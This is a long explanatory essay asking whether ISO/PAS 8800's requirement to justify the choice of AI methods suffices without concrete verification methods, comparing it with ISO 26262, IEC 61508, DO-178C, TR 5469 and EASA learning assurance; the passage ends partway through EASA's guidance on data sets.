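# Is a justification that AI methods can meet safety requirements enough without concrete verification methods?

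## What the requirement says and the terms needed to judge it

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary form of standard, for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published it in December 2024. It applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. Its main concern is machine learning, in which training on data, rather than a programmer's instructions, sets how a component behaves. ISO wrote it for use alongside two older standards: ISO 26262, on hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, on hazards from functions that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for conditions on the road.

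Clause 10 of the specification, on selecting AI technologies, requires developers to provide a justification that the technologies and methods they have selected are "capable of fulfilling the AI safety requirements". *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) reproduces the provision and works through an example of the whole development process. Hawkins is a specialist in safety cases at the University of York.

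In its online guide *ISO/PAS 8800*, Validas calls the provision less concrete than traditional software standards, which name methods such as equivalence classes and code coverage for testing small units of a program. Validas sells software tool qualification, so it has a commercial interest in how much evidence developers think they need. It also calls the provision a recommendation, although the original uses "shall", which marks an obligation in ISO documents. The comparison fits this provision better than the whole specification, because a later clause on verification names equivalence classes and boundary values for testing AI components.

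ISO left the provision open on purpose. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that AI has so many applications, and the state of the art moves so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on process or product. The specification instead offers principles from which each project builds its own argument. That position may change, as ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and a series of full standards is to follow. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, became a registered project on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), a proposal from March, would set requirements for any AI technology, and later parts would set more detailed ones for machine learning and other technologies.

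### Safety requirements, verification and validation

A safety requirement is a stated property that a system or component must have to keep risk acceptable. Hawkins's example is camera software that detects stop signs. Analysts first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving are acceptable for the vehicle. They then use the number of signs a car will meet over that distance to calculate the permissible probability of missing any one of them. Each sign appears in many video frames, so the system's architect decides how many frames must contain a detection before the car can respond safely. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance within which the software must detect the sign. The resulting requirement is that the software must detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign stands within 80 metres.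 A companion requirement allows an error of 1.2 metres in the sign's position.

Verification means producing evidence that a system or component meets its specified requirements. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) phrase this as "are we building the system right?" in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for aviation software. Validation means producing evidence that the requirements, and the system built to them, are adequate for the intended use. In the stop-sign example, the developers translate the vehicle-level requirements into a requirement that the model reach a mean average precision of 0.90 on a set of images. This single score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. Measuring the score is verification. Validation, which is harder, requires showing that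 0.90 on images is enough to achieve the 95% and the 1.2 metres on the road.

A requirement in Hawkins's text unintentionally shows why validation matters. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This must mean that the detector should report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. But the sentence can also be read as allowing a false alarm in up to 99% of them, and a test team using that reading could correctly verify a useless detector.

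Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation dataset" for data held back to evaluate a model during development. Good results on that data are not validation in the safety engineer's sense.

The provision on selecting AI methods therefore depends on work done beforehand. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates and similar targets for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has such a breakdown for "level 3" systems, which drive themselves in some conditions while a human stands ready to take over. Without a sound target, a developer can justify a choice of method only against a guessed one.

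### Degrees of rigour and styles of rule

Safety standards use integrity levels to set how much rigour is required, based on risk. A car's brakes, for example, require more rigour than its seat heater. From least to most strict, the levels are Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) A to D for cars, Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) 1 to 4 for industrial equipment, and Development Assurance Levels (DAL) E to A for aviation.

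According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), an analyst assigns an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) to a hazard, and the requirements that guard against the hazard inherit that level. Tables in the standard grade techniques for each level as highly recommended, recommended or neither. For software that must handle errors, for example, graceful degradation (losing some functions while keeping the essential ones) is highly recommended at ASIL C and D. Running independent copies in parallel is recommended at C and highly recommended only at D.

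Such tables come close to prescriptive requirements, which name the methods or activities a developer must or should use. A goal-based requirement states what the developer must achieve and lets the developer choose and justify the means. The provision on selecting AI methods is goal-based because it requires the developer to achieve a result and give reasons, but names no method.

A standard can fall between the two styles. Salay and colleagues proposed moving ISO 26262 partway from one to the other by stating its rules in terms of their intent. For example, one of the standard's techniques forbids programmers to use a variable name for more than one thing. That rule makes no sense for a neural network, but its purpose, to make the component easier for people to understand, still applies. The standard could therefore call for accepted techniques that increase clarity, with different techniques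 for each technology. An assessor would still have something specific to look for, but would need to judge whether a technique counted as "accepted".

A justification here is a recorded, reviewable reason for holding that a choice or result meets a requirement. It is much smaller than an assurance argument, which is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Together with its evidence, an assurance argument forms a safety case. In the stop-sign example, the argument has separate parts for the requirements, the data, the choice of model and the test results, and a justification for the choice of method supports only one of them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the argument in ISO/PAS 8800 as an activity that spans the system's entire life cycle.

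### A braking function, tested the conventional way

A simple function might have a single rule: if the speed exceeds 30 km/h and an obstacle is present, brake. Its speed input might be a whole number from 0 to 250, and its obstacle input either true or false.

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the tester assumes the program will handle alike, so a few tests can represent them all. Speeds here fall into two classes, 0 to 30 and 31 to 250. Combined with the obstacle signal, they give four cases, and the car should brake in only one. Testing 20 km/h and 50 km/h, each with and without an obstacle, covers all four. Speeds outside the range, such as −1, form further classes and need their own rule because they point to a broken sensor. This method needs far fewer tests than trying every speed, but it assumes that the program handles 31 and 180 km/h the same way as 50. For this function,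 an engineer can check the assumption by reading the code, which compares the speed with 30 and uses it for nothing else.

Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class, such as writing "at least 30" where the rule has "more than 30". Testing boundary values catches this error: with an obstacle present, the function must not brake at 30 and must brake at 31. Without an obstacle, the function does not brake at either speed, so the error remains hidden. A thorough tester would also test 0 and 250, and the values just beyond them.

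Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that it is a measure and not a method of testing, a distinction that the Validas comparison blurs. Engineers first derive tests from the requirements, for instance with equivalence classes, and then measure how much of the code those tests reach. The table gives the minimum number of tests each measure requires for the braking function, and the aviation software levels for which the measure was required under DO-178B, the guidance in force when Hayhurst and colleagues wrote.

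| Measure | What the tests must do | Fewest tests | Aviation levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 1 | A, B, C |
| Branch (decision) coverage | Make the decision come out both true and false | 2 | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Show that each condition can by itself change the outcome | 3 | A |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | 4 | none |

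Suppose the programmer has typed "or" in place of "and". One test, 50 km/h with an obstacle, runs every statement, and the faulty function brakes as it should. Adding a test at 20 km/h without an obstacle achieves branch coverage, and the faulty function correctly does not brake. The MC/DC tests are 50 km/h with an obstacle, 20 km/h with an obstacle, and 50 km/h without one. A correct function brakes in the first test but not when the speed is lowered or the obstacle is removed, which shows that each condition affects the result by itself. The faulty function brakes in all three tests, so it fails the last two.

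MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is trivial for two conditions, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne software with decisions of 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests. NASA's software engineering handbook advises using MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical.

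A program can achieve full MC/DC and still be wrong. If the programmer had set the threshold at 40 km/h instead of 30, tests at 20 and 50 would all pass. Moving the three tests to the boundary (31 with an obstacle, 30 with an obstacle, and 31 without one) would expose the mistake. No choice of speeds can show whether 30 km/h was the right threshold, which is a matter for validation. Measuring coverage helps find code that no requirement calls for. If a forgotten maintenance mode could disable the brakes, tests derived from the requirements would never enter it, and the coverage report would show its lines as unexecuted.

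All of this assumes that the signal "obstacle present" is given. In a car with camera-based braking, that signal comes from a learned model, which is a function whose behaviour is determined by training. A neural network contains no readable condition for "obstacle", so equivalence classes and coverage mean much less for it than they do here.

### Capability and achievement

A justification that a method can meet a requirement concerns a type of model, but the car contains one particular model. Let R(m) mean that model m meets the requirement. Capability is the claim that R(m) holds for at least one m that the method can produce. Achievement is the claim that R(m\*) holds for m\*, the model the manufacturer installs. Achievement implies capability, but not the reverse.

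The gap is wide for a learned model. Salay and colleagues point out that training can arrive at any of several solutions, so repeating it on the same data may yield a different model. Hawkins's developers plan for this by training many candidates of one design, a widely used object detector called YOLO. They run all the candidates on internal test data, keep those that reach the required scores, and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. Every candidate came from the same method, so the developers could not have used a justification of the method to tell the good ones from the bad.

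The recorded reasons for choosing YOLO are also modest. Developers have used this type of model successfully for perception in automated driving, and a network from an autonomous truck is a convenient starting point. These are sensible grounds for expecting that the approach can work, but they are not evidence that the finished detector will find a stop sign in fog. The developers get that evidence later, from a separate team's test data and from a robustness analysis. The analysis shows that the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, so it meets the requirement over part of the range.

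An early judgement of capability is still useful because it can rule out a hopeless approach before anyone collects data for it. ISO/PAS 8800 separately calls for evidence that the finished system conforms to its requirements. Developers must also report any shortfall to the team responsible for the surrounding system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that they may have to adjust the safety requirements if the AI system cannot meet them. This can be proper, for example if a second sensor takes over in heavy fog or the car's self-driving mode is disabled in those conditions. It can also amount to weakening the requirements until the model meets them. A reviewer can tell which has happened only from the recorded reasons and the evidence behind them.

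### Three senses of "enough"

Whether a justification is enough depends on its purpose. The least demanding purpose is compliance with the document. An assessor asks whether the developer did what the text requires, and for the provision on selecting methods, a reasoned, reviewable record is enough. Compliance can be worth having even if a buyer learns little about the product from it. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) concerns an audit of automatic emergency braking (AEB) by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. The auditors confirmed that Mobileye's development process complies with ISO 21448, but this finding does not show how often the system will fail to brake for a pedestrian.

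Warranted confidence in safety requires more, namely evidence that would lead a competent and impartial person to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Named test methods do not guarantee this either. Hayhurst and colleagues describe coverage as a definition of "enough", since engineers use it to decide when to stop testing, but concede that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality and that this contributes to the reliance on coverage. Thus, in conventional software, the concreteness that Validas finds lacking in the AI provision concerns the testing, and showing that a thoroughly tested product is safe still takes further argument.

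Even a sound justification may not let an outsider, such as a regulator, an insurer or a rival's customer, check a product or compare it with another. Suppose one supplier reports mean average precision on German road images and another reports missed signs per 1,000 miles in Arizona. Both may have excellent grounds for confidence, but nobody can rank their detectors from these figures. Full MC/DC, by contrast, means much the same thing at every firm. Some standard-setters want comparable numbers for AI too. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports on a new international project under joint Chinese and American leadership. Its main aim is to set quantitative indicators for AI safety, starting from a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which engineers would then divide among the AI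 subsystems.

A shared measure lets people compare products whether or not it reflects how dangerous their errors are. Two detectors could get the same score on the same images even if one failed mostly on distant signs, where the car still has time to correct itself, and the other failed mostly on nearby ones.

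## What vehicle and industrial safety standards require of software and of AI

Measures such as MC/DC are well established in the car industry's software standard, but the standard binds developers to them less strictly than the Validas comparison implies. The standard is the software part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018). ISO confirmed it as current in November 2024, a month before publishing ISO/PAS 8800, so developers now work with both.

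### Unit testing under ISO 26262

A unit is a small piece of a program that engineers test by itself, such as the braking function described earlier. Developers must produce evidence that each unit meets its requirements with the rigour its ASIL demands and contains no undesired functions. ISO lists suitable methods in tables, which Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022) reproduces. The handbook promotes software that Ansys sells for generating and testing car code. The table below combines the two lists that cover the methods Validas mentions. "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

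| Purpose | Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving test cases | Analysis of requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Deriving test cases | Equivalence classes | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Deriving test cases | Boundary values | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Deriving test cases | Error guessing | + | + | + | + |
| Structural coverage | Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
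| Structural coverage | Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Structural coverage | MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

Error guessing means using experience, such as a record of past faults, to choose inputs likely to cause trouble. Statement coverage is recommended one grade less strongly at ASIL C and D than at lower levels, presumably because tests that take every branch also run every statement.

Another table lists fourteen ways to verify a unit. At every ASIL, ISO gives its top grade, "highly recommended", to tests based on the requirements and to automatic searches of the code for known kinds of fault. Fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt values or code to see how the unit responds, gets that grade only at ASIL D. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a unit meets its specification. ISO makes no recommendation for or against it at ASIL A and B and gives it only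 the weaker grade, "recommended", at C and D, so even for brakes ISO does not require proof.

In all three tables, the entries share a number but differ by letter (1a, 1b, 1c), which means they are alternatives. Developers must apply an appropriate combination of methods for the ASIL, "independent of whether they are listed in the table or not". They should prefer methods with higher grades, and must explain why their combination, or even a single method, satisfies the requirement. A firm could therefore test a million random inputs instead of boundary values at ASIL D and still comply, if reviewers accepted its reasons. In some other tables, the entries are numbered 1, 2, 3 and all the recommended methods apply, but a developer may still substitute an unlisted method and give a rationale. ISO also allows a developer to leave any requirement unmet if a rationale explains why this is acceptable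 and someone has evaluated that rationale under the standard's management rules.

Conventional car software therefore also depends on justification. ISO notes that a rationale based on the methods listed in the tables is sufficient, so developers who use those methods know in advance what kind of reasons an assessor will accept. They have to make their own case only if they depart from the list.

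ISO 26262 sets no numerical target for code coverage either. Developers must measure coverage, and where it "is considered insufficient" they must add test cases or give a rationale, according to Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*. Whether a firm with 92% branch coverage at ASIL D complies depends on what the untested branches do and how well the firm explains leaving them untested. ISO adapted the standard from IEC 61508, which covers industrial systems generally. Bullseye, which like Verifysoft sells coverage tools, reports that IEC 61508 recommends 100% coverage but does not require it, and that developers should explain any code the tests miss.

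### Choosing an AI technology and testing the result

Validas compared a rule about choosing a technology with rules about testing a program. A fairer comparison is with the rule in ISO 26262-6 about choosing a programming language. Developers must consider whether the language has an unambiguous and comprehensible definition, suits the management of safety requirements, and supports modular programs and structured code. Guidelines such as MISRA C, a set of rules for writing in C, can make up for what a language lacks. Developers do not have to show that C can fulfill the requirements for a brake controller.

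Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to defend the conclusion that their chosen technology can fulfil the safety requirements, but the clause as Hawkins reproduces it contains no criteria for reaching that conclusion. It addresses the central question, but assessors have to decide for themselves what counts as a good answer. The older rule requires less, and an assessor can check it by reading the language's definition and the coding guidelines.

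The justification is the first of eight requirements that Hawkins lists for Clause 10. Developers must also allocate safety requirements to individual AI components and define sufficient measures to meet them. They must define further measures against the risk from the components' errors, and argue that all these measures together are effective. They must analyse the safety of the system's outputs and check whether differences between the development environment and the car's hardware could affect the safety requirements. For example, a model that met its targets on a powerful workstation might run too slowly in the car.

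Clause 12 covers verification and requires developers to produce evidence that the finished AI system meets its safety requirements. They must derive test cases for AI components using best practices, including "an appropriate combination" of the methods in ISO 26262-6. Hawkins names the same four methods as the table above. Each test case needs pass and fail criteria. Developers must test both the assembled system and any component that can run by itself. Once engineers have built the AI system into the larger system, a final validation must confirm that the AI system fulfils the requirements allocated to it.

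Validas therefore overstates the contrast. A developer who tested a neural network without considering equivalence classes or boundary values would struggle to show compliance with Clause 12, however good the justification under Clause 10. ISO 26262 also still applies to random hardware faults and ordinary programming errors. For example, the conventional rules for unit tests would still cover a mistake in the code that delivers images to a stop-sign detector. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, recommends deciding at the start which parts of a system remain under ISO 26262.

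Clause 8 brings the results together in an assurance argument. It covers the categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and the evaluation of the finished argument. The argument includes both the justification for choosing a technology and the test results, so a reviewer can compare the two. If the developers justified a detector by its success in other vehicles and it then failed in heavy rain, they would have to address the failure in the argument.

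ISO/PAS 8800 also contains duties that have no close parallel in the software tables of ISO 26262-6 and that a comparison of code coverage alone would miss. Developers must plan a life cycle for their datasets, analyse the data for shortcomings that could lead to unsafe behaviour, and trace the data requirements back to the safety requirements. They must also plan for the period after the car goes on sale. The document provides for collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument during that period. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the general change as a shift in focus from the implementation to the data and tools.

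### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

Even so, developers of conventional software can rely on some things that the requirements in Hawkins's guide do not offer to developers of AI.

| Matter | ISO 26262-6, for a software unit | ISO/PAS 8800, for an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of technology | Four criteria for a programming language | A justification that the technology is capable of fulfilling the requirements |
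| Deriving test cases | Four methods, graded by ASIL | The same four methods, with no separate grades |
| Completeness of testing | Three measures of structural coverage, graded by ASIL | Test cases must "adequately verify" the requirements |
| Pass mark | No percentage for coverage; more tests or a rationale if it is insufficient | Pass/fail criteria that the developer sets |

Clause 12 refers to the list of methods in ISO 26262-6, so a developer could use that standard's ASIL grades, but the wording does not clearly require this. Two firms building detectors for the same hazard could therefore reasonably choose different amounts of testing. An assessor who thought one of them had done too little would have no AI-specific table to cite.

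The lack of acceptance thresholds matters more for AI than for conventional code. ISO 26262-6 sets no such thresholds, but conventional code hardly needs them. If the braking function does not brake at 31 km/h with an obstacle present, it has a fault that must be fixed. Hawkins's stop-sign detector, by contrast, may miss the sign in 5% of frames and still meet its requirement, so a failure on one image does not show that the detector falls short. ISO includes guidance on designing metrics and thresholds in the chapter on deriving safety requirements, but each project has to decide how many failures are too many, and on which images.

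The gap in structural coverage is harder to fill. Both documents require developers to justify confidence that a component has no unintended functionality. In conventional software, coverage provides part of that justification, as in the case of the forgotten maintenance mode. ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the objective, but the requirements in Hawkins's guide include no equivalent measure for a learned model.

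*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggested keeping the coverage rule but changing the measures. Branch coverage and MC/DC apply directly to decision trees, which are learned sequences of simple checks on the input. For deep neural networks, the paper suggested newly proposed measures such as neuron coverage, which is how many of a network's internal units the tests activate. Developers with insufficient coverage would still have to add tests or give a rationale.

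ISO 26262-6 provides a precedent for accepting a substitute measure. When a tool generates code from a graphical model, engineers may measure coverage on the graphical model instead of the code, but only if they have evidence that the model's coverage is representative of the code's. By the same standard, a coverage measure for neural networks would need evidence that low coverage indicates untested behaviour.

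ISO said it set no detailed requirements because AI applications vary so much and change so quickly. The applications do vary widely, since the specification covers any AI method and any vehicle function, from recognising traffic signs to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. A score for how well boxes fit around signs would be useless for the engine. ISO 26262-6 also covers very different functions, but it can use one set of tables because its coverage measures apply to statements, branches and conditions, which all programs contain. Neural networks have no agreed equivalent. Methods that look only at performance may transfer more easily. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* found its statistical methods largely applicable whatever the underlying technology, although machine learning required extra care about over-fitting, where a model learns its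 training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

The better reason for leaving methods out of a binding text is that AI methods change quickly. Seven years passed between the first and second editions of ISO 26262-6. A table of AI methods written for the 2018 edition might well have included neuron coverage, whose value researchers have since disputed, and firms would still be measuring it today. This is a reason to keep the methods out of a document that ISO seldom revises, but ISO could still put them in a separate document and update it more often.

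### A German rule and its AI blueprints

VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a rule published by the German association for electrical engineering (VDE), looks like a place to find the missing methods and metrics. It covers "autonomous/cognitive systems" in any industry, and the VDE promises requirements for verifying and qualifying them. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) is the part about individual technologies, where one would expect the most detail.

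Putzer and Wozniak, of the Munich research institute fortiss, explain the approach behind the rule in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a paper they wrote to contribute to it. They see firms' ad hoc development of AI components as one of the main obstacles to approving systems that contain them. Engineers have long had process models for ordinary hardware and software that ensure some rigour, and the resulting records can support an assurance argument. Putzer and Wozniak therefore propose a "reference lifecycle", a logical sequence of phases that leads to a finished system and its assurance case. Firms can fit their own way of working to these phases. Requirements carry a Trustworthiness Performance Level, a single scale that covers safety and other aspects such as security and privacy.

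A lifecycle that has to suit every AI technique cannot contain the details of each one. Those details go into an "AI blueprint", a worked-out way of applying one AI methodology within the general lifecycle. Putzer and Wozniak suggest that a process published by Kurd, Kelly and Austin in 2006 could serve as a blueprint. In this process, developers express what they already know about a problem as symbolic rules and insert these into a neural network. After training, they extract the refined rules from the network, so that it is no longer a black box. However, extracting the rules is NP-hard, so the computation can become impractical as networks grow.

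The German rule therefore offers a place for the missing methods and metrics, but VDE names no test method, metric or threshold in its description of the 2025 part. VDE also remarks that the functions of AI systems "cannot simply be tested (by humans)". A firm with a good blueprint for its chosen technique would have much of what ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open. Without one, somebody would first have to write the blueprint and show that it works, which would again require a justification.

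### From discouraging AI to classifying it

Industrial safety engineers were initially more sceptical. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the table of techniques for software architecture rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The entry covers AI that corrects faults, not machine learning in general. A developer may still use the technique, giving reasons and seeking the assessor's agreement. Putzer and Wozniak likewise describe the traditional attitude as discouraging AI for safety-related tasks without prohibiting it. They cite a 2015 study of drive-by-wire vehicles, in which Bergmiller judged neural networks unsuitable mainly because people cannot interpret them.

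ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, have since published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469 that tries to sort AI technologies instead of judging them all together. The report notes that mature safety standards did not cover AI, and that some forbade it. It starts from how well people understand the problem that the AI solves. If a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs, a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and developers can show that it is compatible with safety requirements. Showing this is much harder when no such relationship is known.

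TR 5469 sorts technologies into three classes. Developers can assess a Class I technology with existing safety standards. A small decision tree is a plausible candidate, since conventional coverage measures apply to it directly. Existing standards do not fully cover a Class II technology, but developers can identify additional methods that give it the properties it needs. A Class III technology is one for which developers cannot identify such methods. TR 5469 combines these classes with "usage levels", which reflect the AI's final impact on the system, to give a rough idea of the relative risk.

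For AI that cannot comply with existing standards directly, the drafters divide the system's development and operation into three stages. Developers select the properties that matter at each stage, such as robustness, and derive acceptance criteria from them. The drafters also describe obstacles to verification, including the lack of a specification fixed in advance, limited test coverage and gradual changes in the environment. A system that continues to learn in use is especially hard to verify, because its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

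These classes could make the justification in ISO/PAS 8800 more informative. A developer who placed a detector in Class II would have to name the methods that make up for the limits of the older standards. Placing it in Class III would mean admitting that no adequate methods were known, and it is hard to see how the developer could then justify the choice. But ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use the classes or usage levels. Its introduction mentions Class I only as an example of AI for which applying ISO 26262 is enough.

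TR 5469 is also only a technical report, so it provides information but does not set requirements. ISO and the IEC are preparing a technical specification on the same subject, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. The comment period on the committee draft of its Part 3, which consists of examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

### Guidance on testing AI

More concrete advice on testing comes from outside the safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, 2025) adapts a general series of software-testing standards to AI systems in any field. Testers list what could go wrong, rate how likely and how serious each problem would be, and then choose tests accordingly. They might review the training data for one risk, and for another divide the inputs into equivalence classes and measure the share of those classes that their tests reach.

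TS 42119-2 adds two levels of testing between the usual unit tests and integration tests. Data quality testing examines the data behind a model, and model testing examines the trained model as a whole. Testers can use structural techniques such as branch testing in unit testing, for code "beneath the level of the AI model". The document has separate sections on specialist tests and coverage measures for the model itself. It gives developers more guidance than Clause 12 does because it separates the code that runs a model from the behaviour the model has learned.

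It still requires judgement. Each project chooses its tests based on its own analysis of its risks, and the drafters acknowledge that the best response to a risk may involve no testing. A firm might instead accept the risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan. In a safety case, the firm would still have to persuade a reviewer that its analysis was sound.

A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of TS 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation rather than testing. Evaluation includes statistical analysis, benchmarks and measures of calibration, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. According to the draft, evidence can go out of date. Engineers have tested self-driving cars mostly among human drivers, and as more self-driving cars appear, traffic will differ from the conditions in those tests.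 The draft deliberately does not specify one approach for all AI systems. A vote on the final draft ended in September 2025, and in October the draft went back to the committee.

In March 2026 SAE International, an engineering association, published *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (J3321), an information report with no mandatory requirements. Its methods are general and not limited to safety. It also covers developers' use of generative AI to produce code, test scenarios and benchmarks, which then need verification themselves. A mistake in this material could be hard to notice, since a faulty test scenario might make a faulty detector appear to work.

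Firms can use such guidance to support an assurance argument, but an assessor could not fail a firm just for ignoring J3321. It may still affect assessments indirectly, because Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires "best practices" for deriving test cases. If most firms adopted the methods in these documents, a developer who used weaker ones would find it harder to claim best practice.

### The planned ISO 8800 series

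Work has begun on the full standards that are to follow ISO/PAS 8800. ISO registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects on 7 October 2026. Part 2 will cover general requirements, define the AI safety life cycle and serve as the foundation for "more detailed requirements in subsequent parts". Those later parts could cover specific methods, such as machine learning, and give examples of applications.

This structure addresses both of ISO's reasons for leaving out detailed requirements. A part on machine learning would not have to suit every other kind of AI, and ISO could revise it without reopening the general rules. Part 2 alone is unlikely to supply tests for neural networks, because its requirements are meant to be independent of the technology. Its scope statement doesn't give titles or dates for the later parts, and registration is an early stage that comes before a committee draft. For now, developers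 who want a test for unintended behaviour in a neural network must find one themselves and defend it in their assurance argument.

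## What aviation authorities require of machine learning

Aircraft makers, like car makers, have few accepted tests for neural networks, and an authority must approve their systems before they fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for now accepts machine learning only in functions whose failure would do limited harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is steering its first applicants towards such functions too. Both judge learned models against the assurance they expect of conventional software, whose main standard is DO-178C.

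### How DO-178C works

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued it as ED-12C. DO-178C replaced DO-178B, the guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues explained. EASA and the FAA accept it as a way to show that airborne software complies with their regulations. An applicant may propose another way but must convince the authority to accept it.

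Developers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists five classes of hazard: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. These correspond to Development Assurance Levels (DAL) A to E. The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply: 71 at DAL A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. It also determines how many of these someone independent of the work must check, from 30 at DAL A to two at D.

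Many of DO-178C's objectives require each step from requirements to design, code and tests to agree with the one before. Others concern structural coverage, with the same measures for each level as in DO-178B and MC/DC only at DAL A. MC/DC is an objective in DO-178C, whereas ISO 26262-6 treats it as one of several alternatives even at ASIL D. A firm working under DO-178C that would rather test a million random inputs therefore needs the authority's consent.

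DO-178C lets developers decide which tests to write and how many, though it advises using equivalence classes and boundary values and calls for tests with abnormal inputs. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, developers have to find out why. Developers and the authority also agree in advance on how to measure whether the testing is complete.

### Why such standards do not suffice for learned models

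SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. In April 2021 it published a "statement of concerns", which concluded that conventional methods could not by themselves give enough confidence in machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, summarises the reasoning. In conventional development, engineers start from knowledge they can write down as requirements. They design software that others can read and audit, and they can trace the source code to the functions it serves. With a learned model, data replaces much of the written knowledge, and people cannot directly understand the design or trace its details to any function.

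In the braking function described earlier, the number 30 in the code comes from a requirement. A neural network may contain thousands of weights, and a value such as 0.173 can't be traced to a requirement in this way. The FAA describes the links in the chain as broken, because the lowest-level requirements for a learned model are the model itself. Coverage also fails as a measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

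The committee also doubted that developers could show their training data was sufficient, or that they could predict unintended behaviour with the usual methods. It saw a difficulty in connecting a component with a known error rate to systems whose designers expect the same correct answer every time.

The FAA does not think its regulations need to change, but it considers the guidance on how to show compliance inadequate. The regulations require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and the agency expects this requirement to work for learned models as it did for software. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority goes further in *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, where it finds the certification specifications themselves inadequate. On the FAA's view, a goal-based rule can stay unchanged even though the methods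 for meeting it are missing. Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 leaves car makers in a similar position.

### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

EASA describes learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Learning assurance means the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence in a learned component. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component meets its requirements, generalises (performs well on data it has not seen), and is robust.

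Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. In 2020, a project by EASA and the company Daedalean adapted this into a W. The first V runs down from the requirements to the data and training, then up to a verified model. The second runs down to putting the model on the aircraft's hardware, then up through verification of the installed component.

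One of EASA's example applications is a visual landing guidance system, in which a camera locates the runway. Engineers would write requirements for the camera and define its operational design domain (ODD) as a set of parameters with ranges, including weather, time of year, and image properties such as brightness and blur from vibration. Experts review whether the list is complete. Engineers also specify the quality of the data, including its origin, its accuracy and how people should label it.

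**Data.** Developers collect data that matches the operational design domain (ODD) and divide it into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, compare candidates on the validation set and judge the final model on the test set. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two. Ideally, the test data comes from real flights, with synthetic data for cases such as the limits of the flight envelope. If the model fails the test and the engineers revise it, they may need a new test set, because they have begun to fit their work to the old one.

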